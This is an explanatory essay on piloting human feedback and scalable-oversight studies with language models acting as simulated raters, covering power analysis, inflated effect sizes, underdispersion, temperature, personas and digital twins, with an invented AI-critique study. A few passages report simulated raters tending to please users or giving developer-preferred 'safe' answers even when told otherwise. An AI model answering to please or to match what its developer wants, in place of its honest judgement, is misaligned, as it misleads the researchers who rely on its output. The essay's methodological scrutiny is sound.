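# How piloting human feedback studies on simulated raters can distort the final experiment

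## What is a simulated pilot, and what can the human study take over from it?

In a human feedback study, people called raters judge the output of an AI system. A rater might choose the better of two chatbot answers, mark a sentence as true or false, or decide which of two models in a debate is correct. AI companies train their models on judgements like these. Researchers also collect them to learn how well people can supervise AI on work that is too hard to check unaided, and which aids help. Research on such aids is called scalable oversight.

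A simulated pilot is a trial run of a human feedback study in which language models replace the human raters. Researchers run it to settle the design before they recruit and pay anyone.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences, or items, from answers by Google's Gemini models. They found their raters on Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants, and recruited for 800 hours of rating in the first round alone. The 475 people who took part were right 75.1 percent of the time on average. In ten further experiments, the team gave separate groups different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker, ranging from search results alone to its full reasoning and verdict, and compared the groups' accuracy. Before the first rater logged in, the team had to decide how many raters to pay for, which items to show them,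 how to phrase the instructions and what answer options to offer.

An ordinary pilot, run with people, helps with those decisions. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes how, in annotation projects, several people label the same documents, and the team measures how often they agree and rewrites the guidelines where they don't. Survey researchers ask a few respondents to think aloud, to learn how they understood each question.

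Pilots also help researchers choose a sample size. For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the team first piloted a shortened version of the experiment on 35 people, with 5 questions each instead of 10. They wanted to check that the software worked and estimate roughly how often people answered correctly. They knew that 35 people were too few to give a reliable figure for any single question, so they relied on the average across questions. They assumed a size for the effect of persuasion instead of estimating it from the pilot, then calculated how large a study they needed to detect it.

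The case for simulated pilots starts with the weaknesses of human ones. Human pilots are small, so their results are noisy. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that researchers who carry forward only the statistically significant effects from a small pilot will carry forward many flukes. Pilot participants may also come from the same pool as the research team, and Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) warn in *UnexpectedParrots* that such participants tend to share the team's blind spots.

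### How a simulated pilot runs

The researcher begins with a persona prompt, a description of a person that the model receives before the question. It can be a single line on age, job and politics, or a whole biography. The researcher then gives the model the item, with the instructions a human rater would see. The model returns an answer, often after some written reasoning. The researcher repeats this many times, with the same persona and with others, for every item and every experimental condition. Together, these answers are called a silicon sample. The researcher analyses it like human data, calculating the average in each condition and the spread around it, and identifying the items that most simulated raters got wrong.

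*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) gives a clear example, though from economics. It asks a model whether it is fair for a hardware store that sells snow shovels for $15 to raise the price the morning after a snowstorm. In the classic version of the question, put to Canadians in the 1980s, the new price was $20. Horton and colleagues varied the new price ($16, $20, $40 or $100) and gave the model one of six political personas, from socialist to libertarian. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to 1 and collected 100 answers for each of the 24 combinations of price and persona. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were identical, so the 2,400 answers are not equivalent to answers from 2,400 people.

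Hazra and colleagues built a more elaborate version. Their system reads a draft study and generates 50 personas to fit the study's target population, each with a biography written without access to the study. One is a 63-year-old maker of tatami mats in Kurashiki who left school at fifteen. Each persona then answers the questionnaire one question at a time, and the system stores each answer with the reasoning that preceded it.

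A researcher can also drop the role-play and ask the model to predict, as an outside expert, how people would respond, or to state what share of them would pick each option. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) reviews studies in which simulated behaviour shifted with the model, the persona, the phrasing of the prompt, the order of the options and the format of the response. Results from "the simulated raters" therefore describe one configuration of these settings.

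### The case for it

The first reason to pilot on simulated raters is to save money and time. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, notes that expert ratings are expensive and hard to scale, while a model's ratings are fast and cheap. Horton and colleagues ran all the experiments in their paper in minutes, for what they call a trivial amount of money. Some raters are also hard to recruit. A team that needs doctors or lawyers may not want to use up a dozen of them on a draft of the study, and *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026) gives limited access to participants as one motive for rehearsing on models.

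Horton and colleagues call piloting the "most obvious use" of simulated people. They suggest trying out many variants of a design, checking whether behaviour depends on the exact wording, and using the results to inform power calculations, which determine how many participants a study needs. (All three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software runs such simulations.) In the position paper *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) hold that simulations are already good enough for pilot studies, meaning preliminary runs that reveal problems and estimate effect sizes for a later study with people. They acknowledge that simulated answers vary too little, misrepresent some groups, tend towards pleasing the user, are produced in unhumanlike ways and may fail in unfamiliar settings. They argue that such errors are acceptable in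 a pilot because researchers use its results to choose methods and don't publish them as findings about people.

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, reached a similar view, though she started out more sceptical. In a May 2025 post on the blog *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*, she doubted that models would ever substitute well for participants, partly because their answers vary less than people's and their results tend to be more extreme. But she reasoned that if thorough piloting is good, models can help with it. For instance, a researcher could use them to think through the range of effects that different kinds of participants might show before calculating a sample size.

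The social scientist Luke Hewitt has tested model predictions against dozens of past experiments and found a strong correlation. He told Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, that he would "definitely" simulate a study on climate attitudes or vaccine trust before running it. He thinks trust in the model matters less when it only helps to pick the experimental conditions or the wording of a question.

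Hullman's proposal is the most careful of these, since a range of possible effects makes it natural for a researcher to plan for the least favorable one. Anthis and colleagues have in mind an estimated effect size, which is a single number that fits straight into a sample-size calculator. None of these advocates recommends pasting a model's output into the formula unexamined, but that is easy to do when a deadline is near and the simulated data are already in a spreadsheet.

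They share the assumption that the pilot's mistakes do little harm because a later human study will correct them. This reasoning works well for the pilot's conclusions, but much less well for mistakes that carry over into the design of the human study.

### An illustrative study of AI critiques

In an invented study, each rater marks 20 AI answers right or wrong. Half of the raters work alone. The other half see an AI-written critique next to each answer, pointing out possible errors. The outcome is the percentage of answers each rater judges correctly, and the study tests whether critiques raise it.

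Suppose they really do, by 4 percentage points on average, and that raters' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard deviation measures spread, and is roughly the typical distance between one rater's score and the group's average. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of raters score within 20 points of the average.

Much of that spread is between-rater variance, meaning that some people are better at this than others or try harder. Some of it is luck, because even a rater who is right three times out of four in the long run will vary by around 10 percentage points from one batch of 20 answers to the next.

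Suppose the researchers rehearse the study on simulated raters, and the rehearsal shows a gain of 8 points and a standard deviation of 14. These invented figures err in the same direction as real simulations. Hullman and colleagues reviewed comparisons between models and people, and report that simulated effects are on average too large and that several studies found simulated answers varied too little.

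The effect size is the difference between the two conditions. Four points and 8 points are raw effect sizes. Researchers usually standardise them by dividing by the standard deviation, which gives Cohen's d, because a gain of 4 points is easy to see when everyone scores about the same and hard to see when scores vary widely.

| | True values for people | Simulated pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from critiques | 4 points | 8 points |
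| Standard deviation across raters | 20 points | 14 points |
| Standardised effect (Cohen's d) | 0.20 | 0.57 |

The pilot has doubled the gain and cut the spread by less than a third. These two errors multiply, so the standardised effect comes out nearly three times too large. If scores are bell-shaped and one rater is drawn at random from each group, the rater with critiques does better about 56 percent of the time with a d of 0.20, and about 66 percent of the time with the pilot's d of 0.57.

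Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A study detects an effect when its result is statistically significant, which by the usual convention means that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5 percent of the time. If the critique study were run 1,000 times, each time with fresh raters, and the difference were significant in 800 of those runs, the power would be 80 percent, a common target. Researchers sometimes simulate such repeated runs on a computer. The persuasion team with the 35-person pilot simulated 1,000 runs of its experiment under an assumed true effect (a d of about 0.27) and counted the runs in which the planned analysis detected it.

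Power rises with the number of raters and with the effect size. In a power analysis, the researcher fixes the power and the effect size and solves for the number of raters. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people check the answers of a model they know is usually but not always right. They recruited 192 participants because, by their analysis, that number gave them 85 percent power to detect a d of 0.2 in their main test of whether people who had talked with the model were more accurate than the model alone. The true effect in the critique study is also a d of 0.2, but comparing two separate groups of raters takes more people to reach the same power.

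### Four routes from the model to the human study

Suppose the researchers run the critique study with human raters and analyse only those raters' answers. The scores will spread by about 20 points, because that is how much these raters differ, whatever the pilot showed. With random assignment, the difference between the groups will be centred on the true 4 points. So the model's variance does not enter the data in a study like this.

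The human study takes its design from the model, which can influence the numbers in the power analysis, the choice of items, the wording, and whether researchers run the study at all.

The power analysis is the most direct of these. If the researchers plan for a d of 0.57 when the true value is 0.20, they will recruit far too few raters. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recounts that Bisbee and colleagues put model-generated statistics into a standard power formula and got a sample size that was a fraction of what a human study would require. The human data will expose part of the mistake, since the researchers can see that the standard deviation is 20 rather than the planned 14, but by then they will have spent the budget. The result will probably miss significance, and people easily read that as evidence that critiques don't work.

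The loss is harder to see when simulated raters are used to choose items. Suppose researchers want the 20 most informative of 200 candidate answers. They might reasonably drop those that every simulated rater judges correctly, since a critique can't improve on a perfect score, and perhaps those that every simulated rater gets wrong. But a language model given the persona of a nurse from Ohio still has a language model's knowledge, so it may easily check an answer that a real nurse would misjudge without a critique. Human raters never see the discarded items, so the final data can't show that dropping them was a mistake. The selection also affects how much scores vary among the human raters, because a set that nearly everyone finds easy leaves little room for difference. The final study still measures human variation, but only on items selected using a model.

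Question wording is probably the safest thing to take over from a simulated pilot. One draft question in the work of Hazra and colleagues asked how often people had recently come across online content made with AI. Simulated respondents who knew little about AI reasoned that they would be bad at spotting such content and answered "rarely", while those who knew AI well reasoned the opposite way and answered "often". The wording did not separate how much AI content there was from how much of it a person could recognise, so the system proposed asking about content that respondents *believed* was made with AI. Once this flaw is pointed out, readers can see it in the question itself, whether or not real people would reason like the personas. Hazra and colleagues therefore maintain that a persona need not be accurate to be useful. It is riskier to conclude that instructions are clear because a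 model followed them easily, since they may still confuse a tired person reading on a phone.

The last thing a team can take from a simulated pilot is the decision to run the human study or drop it. Hullman and colleagues describe a strategy called simulate-then-validate, in which researchers simulate many possible studies and run only the promising ones with people. They see its appeal, because good ideas are rare and human pilots are noisy, but they warn that when most true effects are small, even a slight bias in the model can fill the list of promising designs with false leads. The human study can catch those false leads, but it can't catch a good design that was dropped after the simulation. In the critique study, the simulated raters could have shown no gain because the models already knew most of the answers and had little use for a critique. A team short of money might well have dropped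 the study then, and would never have found the 4-point gain in human raters.

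## How well do simulated people predict the result of an experiment?

Language models are fairly good at predicting which treatment in an experiment will have the larger effect, but much worse at predicting how large the effect will be.

The most favourable evidence is a *Nature* paper, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026). Hewitt is one of the supporters of simulated pilots from the previous section. The team built an archive of 70 US survey experiments, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. All the experiments used nationally representative samples, and the original researchers had preregistered them, recording their plans before collecting data. Preregistration makes the archive a fairer test because it left those researchers less room to pick the analysis with the most striking result.

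In a typical survey experiment, some respondents see a message, such as an argument for a carbon tax, others don't, and everyone answers the same question. The team prompted GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, with personas of a representative mix of Americans, asked it to estimate how each person would answer in each condition, and compared the average answers between conditions.

These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. A correlation of 1 means the predictions and results fall on a straight rising line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. In the 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different version of the archive, with 476 effects. In the *Nature* version, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of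 many people, and prominent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also did well.

The correlations were lower for a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests how many different treatments affect the same outcome, for example a dozen text messages that all encourage people to get a flu shot. GPT-4 still did about as well as pooled forecasts from experts. But the lower correlations are relevant to human feedback studies, because a team designing one often wants to know which of several similar aids helps raters most.

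Ashokkumar and colleagues also found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. In a commentary on the paper, Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology says the predicted effects were around twice their real size.

Ashokkumar and colleagues used their archives to assess applications including pilot testing, selecting interventions, and identifying effects that need replication. They also surveyed 460 social scientists about likely uses and risks, and conclude that models can augment experiments. Bickley suggests that simulations could supplement human pilots. The results support using simulations to refine treatments more than to estimate effects. For example, suppose a team will use AI critiques only if they raise accuracy by at least 5 points. In a simulation that doubles every effect, a critique that really adds 3 points will appear to add 6, so the team will mistakenly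 consider it worthwhile.

Bickley notes that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. A research team can collect human forecasts with little effort by asking a few colleagues to write down their guesses before anyone looks at the simulation.

### Effects that people did not show

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 to test whether the models reach the same conclusions as the original studies. This is a less selective goal than ranking. In these experiments, participants read about an invented situation, often set at work, and report how they would react. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, Li Ning chose this type because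 respondents need no personal experience of the situation.

Each model reproduced between 73 and 81 percent of the main effects but only 46 to 63 percent of the interactions. In an interaction, one factor changes the effect of another, as when critiques help novices but not experts. So a simulated pilot is less reliable for predicting who benefits from an aid than for predicting whether it helps on average.

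These rates also reflect some help from the researchers. In the Tsinghua University study, the models sometimes struggled with concepts familiar to people or gave identical answers on every run, so the team added explanations to the materials and set constraints to simulate a more diverse population. A researcher who pastes in a questionnaire unchanged might get worse results.

Success rates were much lower for studies on race, gender and ethics. Li Ning told the university that models tended to pick ethically "safe" answers even when instructed to ignore social norms, and attributed this to their developers' safeguards. Raters in preference labelling often have to judge which of two answers is less offensive or less biased, and on these questions a simulated rater may answer as its developer would like people to answer.

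When the original study found no significant effect, the models still produced one in 68 to 83 percent of cases. They reproduced main effects at a similar rate, so a statistically significant result in a simulated pilot is almost no evidence that people will show an effect.

Suppose a team has 100 ideas for helping raters, of which 50 work and 50 do nothing. At the middle of each range, simulated pilots would give a significant result for about 39 of the ideas that work and about 38 of those that don't. Of those 77 ideas, 51 percent work, compared with 50 percent of the original 100. At the most favourable end of both ranges, the figure rises only to 54 percent.

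This calculation treats the original human results as the truth, which can slightly understate the models' accuracy because some human studies are too small or too noisy to detect a real effect. Cui and colleagues suggest that cleaner data may explain part of the difference. Li Ning's explanation is that people are distracted by many thoughts, while a model called many times is essentially the same model each time, so differences within each group shrink and differences between groups grow.

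Another, simpler reason to distrust significance tests on simulated data is that researchers can generate as many simulated raters as they like, and with enough of them any difference becomes significant. In the critique study from the previous section, the simulated scores had a standard deviation of 14 points. A difference of 1 point between conditions would be far from significant with 100 simulated raters per group but significant with about 1,500. The extra 1,400 raters per group would give a more precise estimate of the model's own quirks but add no information about people.

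### Ranking designs and sizing them

Predicted effects can have a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones and still be off by a factor of two in size, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. The table below shows how many accuracy points each of four invented versions of the AI critique adds. One simulation doubles every effect, and the other doubles it and then adds 3 points.

| Critique | Real gain | Simulation that doubles | Simulation that doubles and adds 3 |
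|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Version B | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Version C | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Version D | 6 | 12 | 15 |

Both simulations correlate perfectly with the real gains and correctly rank version D first, so a team could use either to pick the best critique. But it would miscalculate how many raters it needs with either one, and the second simulation also shows a gain for version A, which has no effect.

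Cui and colleagues found even larger inflation than the *Nature* team did. Their simulated effects were about two to three times the human ones on Fisher's z, a scale for comparing effects from different kinds of studies. For small effects, z is nearly proportional to Cohen's d, so a real d of 0.20 would appear as roughly 0.40 to 0.61. The d of 0.57 in the previous section's invented pilot falls inside that range.

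Halving every simulated effect wouldn't reliably correct it, because simulations don't inflate all effects equally and can even understate them. *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a paper from Spotify, used an archive of thousands of experiments in which the website Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same story. The researchers asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, what share of typical users would click on each headline. The predictions recovered only 39 percent of the real effect, so halving them would have left about a fifth of it.

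The preprint *LLMs in the Lab* also found differences between models. It gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the preregistrations of real trials, including one on mathematical reasoning and one on social judgement, and had them generate a full dataset of participants. All three got the direction of the effects right, but Gemini consistently overestimated their size. Perplexity came closest to the human data. A correction factor would therefore have to come from the same model doing the same kind of task.

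The 0.85 correlation may not hold for ranking three wordings of the same instruction. It describes effects from 70 different experiments, and some of those treatments were probably much stronger than others. Differences that large are easier to predict than differences between similar wordings.

By a rough calculation, a model whose predicted effects correlate at 0.85 with the real ones puts a random pair of treatments in the right order about 82 percent of the time, assuming both sets of effects follow a bell curve. If the candidate treatments differ only a third as much as those in the archive, and the model's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to about 0.47 and the model gets 66 percent of pairs right. That may be good enough for a free first pass. The lower correlations in the megastudies fit this pattern, though other differences between the archives could explain them.

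Simulations also have a mixed record at predicting behaviour outside surveys. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, built an automated system to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments, which test treatments on people in everyday settings. It was right 78 percent of the time, but for most experiments it got either all of the conclusions right or all of them wrong. It also did worse on topics involving ethnicity or social norms.

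### Could the models simply remember the results?

Language models are trained on text that includes published research, so a model might "predict" an experiment's result because the paper was in its training data. Its accuracy on old studies would then be little evidence of how well it predicts new ones, such as a planned human feedback study, which has no published result to recall.

Researchers test this with studies whose results became public only after the model's training data ended. The 2024 working paper by Hewitt and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished studies, slightly higher than for the whole archive. In the *Nature* version, the correlations also stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the cutoff date. Chen and colleagues ran a similar check on papers from 2024.

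*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is the largest recent test of this kind. Vivalt gave models the preregistrations and analysis plans of 39 papers and scored their forecasts of 3,068 standardised effects, all from results released after the models' cutoff dates. The forecasts did substantially better than either predicting no effect every time or predicting the average effect found in the other papers.

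So memorisation can't explain most of the models' success on ordinary social science experiments, but it does seem to matter for famous ones. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested AI agents on five classic psychological effects, including the conformity found in Solomon Asch's experiment, where people go along with a group's obviously wrong answer on about 37 percent of the critical trials. Some of the effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, so in those cases the agents were acting out a textbook result they recognised.

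The team had planned to give each effect a single replication score, but dropped the idea because one number hid the differences in kind between effects. Similarly, if simulated raters reproduce a well-known bias, such as anchoring, researchers who pilot on models should be wary of taking that as proof that the raters behave like people.

Checks on unpublished studies may overstate how well a model would predict experiments on how people supervise AI. A model can make a good guess about a new survey experiment on vaccine messages without having seen the result, because the experiment resembles hundreds of earlier ones. Experiments on supervising AI are newer and fewer, so a model has less evidence to draw on.

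### Do newer models still get the size wrong?

GPT-4 is more than three years old, and Cui and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier. Models have improved greatly since then, so it is reasonable to expect smaller errors in predicted effect sizes.

The 2026 evidence is mixed. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) rebuilds published experiments and runs AI agents through them as participants. It gives the agents one score, from 0 to 1, for whether their data support the same conclusions as the human data, and another, from −1 to 1, for how well their effect sizes match the human ones. Gemini 3 Flash had the best score for conclusions, at 0.53, but scored only 0.14 for effect sizes. GPT-5 Nano scored 0.36 for conclusions and 0.25 for effect sizes. Both are small, cheap models. Stronger ones may do better, but researchers who need thousands of simulated raters are likely to use cheap models.

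A low score for size can come from predicted effects that are too small as well as too large, and the benchmark paper reports that Gemini 3 Flash makes both errors. GPT-4, by contrast, consistently doubled the size of effects. Dividing every prediction by the same number is therefore less useful for correcting Gemini 3 Flash's errors than GPT-4's.

The agents in *HumanStudy-Bench* tended either to reproduce a human effect closely or to miss it almost entirely. A later paper on the same platform, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), again found polarised results in its 12 studies and limited agreement on effect sizes. Agreement also changed with how the researchers configured the agents. Chen and colleagues' field experiments had the same all-or-nothing pattern. A team runs its pilot on one study, so it can't count on the average accuracy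 these papers report. Its prediction will probably be either quite good or nearly useless, with no obvious sign of which.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (August 2026), an audit of role-played survey answers, found that simulated respondents' answers to related questions were still more closely correlated than people's answers are, and covered too narrow a range. The paper warns that a pilot on such data will overestimate the effect and leave the human study with too few participants.

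Asking a model for a direct forecast may avoid some of this. Vivalt's study did so, without any personas, and compared the forecasts with a forecast of zero. A forecaster who doubled every effect would only tie with one who always predicted zero, because if the real effect is 4 points, forecasts of 8 and zero both miss by 4. Vivalt reports that the study's forecasts did substantially better than zero, which suggests that they were not simply twice too large. The results also suggest that fuller descriptions of a study may help, and a team about to run an experiment usually has a detailed plan it can give the model.

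Another option is to train a model on human data from past experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this with 210 experiments and got better predictions for studies the model had not seen. To get a similar benefit, human feedback researchers would first have to collect a comparable archive of studies in which people judge AI output.

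### Checks that can give false confidence

A researcher might run a simulated pilot several times and trust it if the results agree. Steffen Jahn and three colleagues tested whether such agreement is a good reason to trust simulated data, in work summarised in *Consistently Wrong*, a 2026 post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break. They ran the same survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, each with a human sample from Prolific, and also generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. In total they collected 11,648 observations on 123 survey variables.

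The team compared three ways of generating simulated respondents. When a single prompt produced a whole batch, the results passed its consistency checks across waves 59 percent of the time. Generating respondents one after another raised this to 75 percent. The most elaborate method, which created a diverse set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample, reached 86 percent, close to the 87 percent for the human samples.

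Agreement with the human answers improved much less, and on average stayed below 0.50 in nearly all of the synthetic conditions, including those with highly reproducible answers. The better methods mainly made the model more consistent with itself. Jahn and colleagues also found that demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable from wave to wave, while product perceptions and the relationships between variables were much less stable. A human feedback study usually depends on such relationships, for example whether raters are more accurate when they see a critique.

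Checking whether simulated answers look realistic, for example by comparing their average and spread with human data from an earlier study, is a weak test of whether they predict treatment effects accurately. Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this with three models and an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Realistic answers were only weakly associated with accurate treatment effects. Choosing the model, prompt or target population that gave the most realistic answers sometimes made the predicted effects less accurate. Li found the same pattern in two further experiments, with 20,785 participants across 12 and 27 countries.

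A simulation can closely match human scores in each condition and still mispredict the difference between conditions. Suppose human raters in the critique study score 70 percent without critiques and 74 percent with them. A simulation that gives 72 percent in both conditions is only 2 points off each time, so it looks very realistic, but it predicts no effect. Another simulation that gives 50 and 54 percent is 20 points too low in both conditions, yet it predicts the 4-point gain exactly. A team that adjusts its persona prompts until the simulated scores resemble last year's human scores is making each group more realistic, but may be making its estimate of the difference worse.

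## How does the spread of simulated answers differ from that of human answers?

Simulated raters with the same persona prompt usually agree on whether an AI answer is good, even though people who share an age, job and politics often disagree. Simulated answers therefore tend to spread less widely than human answers to the same question, a pattern researchers call underdispersion. The remaining spread also has different sources, so a simulated pilot can come close to the human standard deviation and still misrepresent how raters differ.

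### Four sources of variance

Suppose 100 people each mark the same 20 AI answers right or wrong and then repeat the task a month later. Their marks can vary for four reasons.

| Source of variance | Example with human raters | What can produce it in a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | A careful rater beats a hurried one on almost any set of items | Persona prompts, or a mix of models |
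| Between items | Nearly everyone misses the same subtle error | The items themselves, though models and people may find different ones hard |
| Rater-by-item disagreement | A nurse catches a dosage error that a generally better rater misses | Persona details that relate to the item, or models with different knowledge |
| Inconsistency on repetition | A rater marks an answer right in March and wrong in April | Sampling temperature |

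When every rater judges the same items, a hard item lowers everyone's score and so doesn't set raters apart. The variance of their scores is then:

between-rater variance + (rater-by-item variance + inconsistency variance) ÷ number of items

The part in brackets shrinks as the test gets longer because lucky and unlucky answers average out, but between-rater variance doesn't depend on the number of items.

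Suppose raters in the critique study get about 60 percent of the items right. If a rater has a 60 percent chance of getting each of 20 items right, the variance of their score is 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 20, or 0.012, which gives a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. This spread comes from chance alone, which here includes both rater-by-item disagreement and inconsistency.

Chance contributes a variance of about 120 squared points to both the human and the simulated scores. Because variances add and standard deviations don't, lasting differences between raters can be estimated by subtracting 120 from each total variance. The human scores have a standard deviation of 20, or a variance of 400. Subtracting 120 leaves 280, which is a between-rater standard deviation of about 17. The simulated scores have a standard deviation of 14, or a variance of 196, which leaves 76 and a between-rater standard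 deviation of about 9. The pilot's total standard deviation is therefore 70 percent of the human one, but its between-rater standard deviation is only about half.

Both between-rater figures are minimums, because chance contributes the full 11 points only if all items are equally hard. If raters had a 90 percent probability of answering correctly on half the items and 30 percent on the rest, chance would contribute about 9 points, and the between-rater figures would rise to about 18 and 11.

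Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, estimated what makes human answers vary, using 2,057 people who answered the same survey questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. After they removed the differences between items, 6.4 percent of the remaining variance came from people's general tendency to answer high or low, 54.8 percent from lasting person-by-item differences, and 38.8 percent from inconsistency. Their example of person-by-item differences is someone who likes jazz and dislikes cilantro more than most people do, which a general tendency to answer high or low would not predict.

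A general tendency that explains 6.4 percent of the variance in single answers would explain about 58 percent of the variance in averages over 20 answers. A persona that captures only the general tendency could therefore be useful for simulating total scores but nearly useless for simulating who disagrees on which item. Preference labelling depends on these item-level disagreements, since one rater may want short answers to medical questions and long ones to history questions. The language model that Ahn and colleagues tested recovered about a third of people's general tendencies but only a tenth of the person-by-item differences.

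### Why a higher temperature doesn't add people

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the software draws one at random using these probabilities. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even. If the model gives "correct" a probability of 99 percent and "incorrect" 1 percent at a temperature of 1, then at a temperature of 2 "incorrect" comes up about 9 percent of the time. If "correct" starts at 99.99 percent instead, "incorrect" comes up only about 1 percent of the time at a temperature of 2.

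*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compared how people and a model interpret focus particles, words such as "only" and "even". The model's answers were highly stable at every temperature from 0 to 2, with 20 samples for each item and condition. The paper explains that repeated runs of one model vary around a single fixed judgement, while people differ because they interpret the sentence differently.

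Suppose a higher temperature did work, and gave every simulated rater a 60 percent chance of getting each item in the critique study right. Their scores on the 20 items would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, due entirely to chance. A simulated rater who did well on the first 10 items would be no more likely than the others to do well on the next 10. With 200 items, the standard deviation would fall to about 3.5 points, while among people it would still be about 17. If the model answers each item separately under one shared prompt, no temperature can raise the standard deviation of 20-item scores above about 11 points, because chance variation is greatest when every item is a coin flip.

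Raising a model's temperature can make the overall distribution of its answers more like the human one. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated an operations management experiment with a model, whose answers clustered on a few options while people's covered a wide range. Raising the temperature spread the model's answers out and brought their distribution closer to people's. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), higher temperatures also increased the variance, but persona-prompted answers from Phi-3, a small model, remained underdispersed at every temperature tested, and more answers were invalid.

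Raising a model's temperature can also distort the relationships between its answers. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) examined correlations between questionnaires, which exist because the same person brings the same outlook to both. In all three models it tested, these correlations moved further from the human ones as the temperature rose above the default. Random noise weakens such correlations. Flipping some answers at random, as the preference simulator AlpacaFarm does, likewise adds inconsistency without adding new people.

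### What personas and a mix of models add

Persona prompts create lasting differences between simulated raters. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona accounted for 92 percent of the variance in models' questionnaire scores, and fluctuation between conversations under identical conditions accounted for about 7 percent. The large share is unsurprising because the experiment deliberately varied the personas' intensity, but the result confirms that a model can stay in character. It doesn't show whether these differences resemble those between real people.

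Mixing several models also creates lasting differences. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open-weight models about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's top choices settled quickly under repeated sampling, but there was little agreement between models even on those choices. The choice of model influenced the results more than the wording of the prompt did.

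Using a mix of models would widen the spread in a pilot, but the amount would depend on which models the team picks. Adding one weak model to the critique study would lower some simulated scores and raise the standard deviation, whether or not any human rater makes that model's mistakes. Also, 50 simulated raters drawn from five models are closer to five raters answering ten times each than to 50 people.

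### Digital twins and the people they model

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee et al., 2024) provided early evidence of underdispersion. It found that ChatGPT's simulated survey answers varied too little and that the same prompt gave significantly different results over a three-month period. The models it used are long out of date, but newer models given far more information about each person still produce answers that vary too little.

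A digital twin is a language model that answers as a specific real person, using a detailed record of that person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and demographics. They ran 19 new preregistered studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the people and their twins. The 1,784 participants rated creative ideas, judged hiring algorithms and decided whether to share news articles, among other tasks.

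The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a twin and its person was 0.20, so the twins' answers accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation between people on a typical outcome. The correlation was 0.145 for personas with only 14 demographic facts and 0.08 for an empty persona. On average, the twins' answers were closer to the empty persona's (0.175 apart on a 0-to-1 scale) than to their own person's (0.252 apart).

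These twins had far more information than a typical persona prompt provides. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, among other variations, but their best correlation was only 0.232, from GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0.

Ahn and colleagues reanalysed this dataset and three others. The simulated standard deviation was typically 63 percent of the human one in the twin data, 58 and 49 percent in two other datasets, and 99 percent in a US election survey. The critique study's invented figure of 70 percent falls within that range.

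Training a model on people's earlier answers can restore the spread without improving the match to individuals. In the twin data, this training raised the typical spread from 63 to 93 percent of the human level, but the person-by-item differences that the model captured fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percent of the variance.

How much this matters depends on what the pilot is for. A team comparing two randomly assigned groups of raters needs a realistic standard deviation but doesn't need to know which raters score high. If the team is deciding whom to recruit, or testing whether a critique helps novices more than experts, it needs each kind of simulated rater to answer as real people of that kind would.

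### Ratings of AI-written feedback

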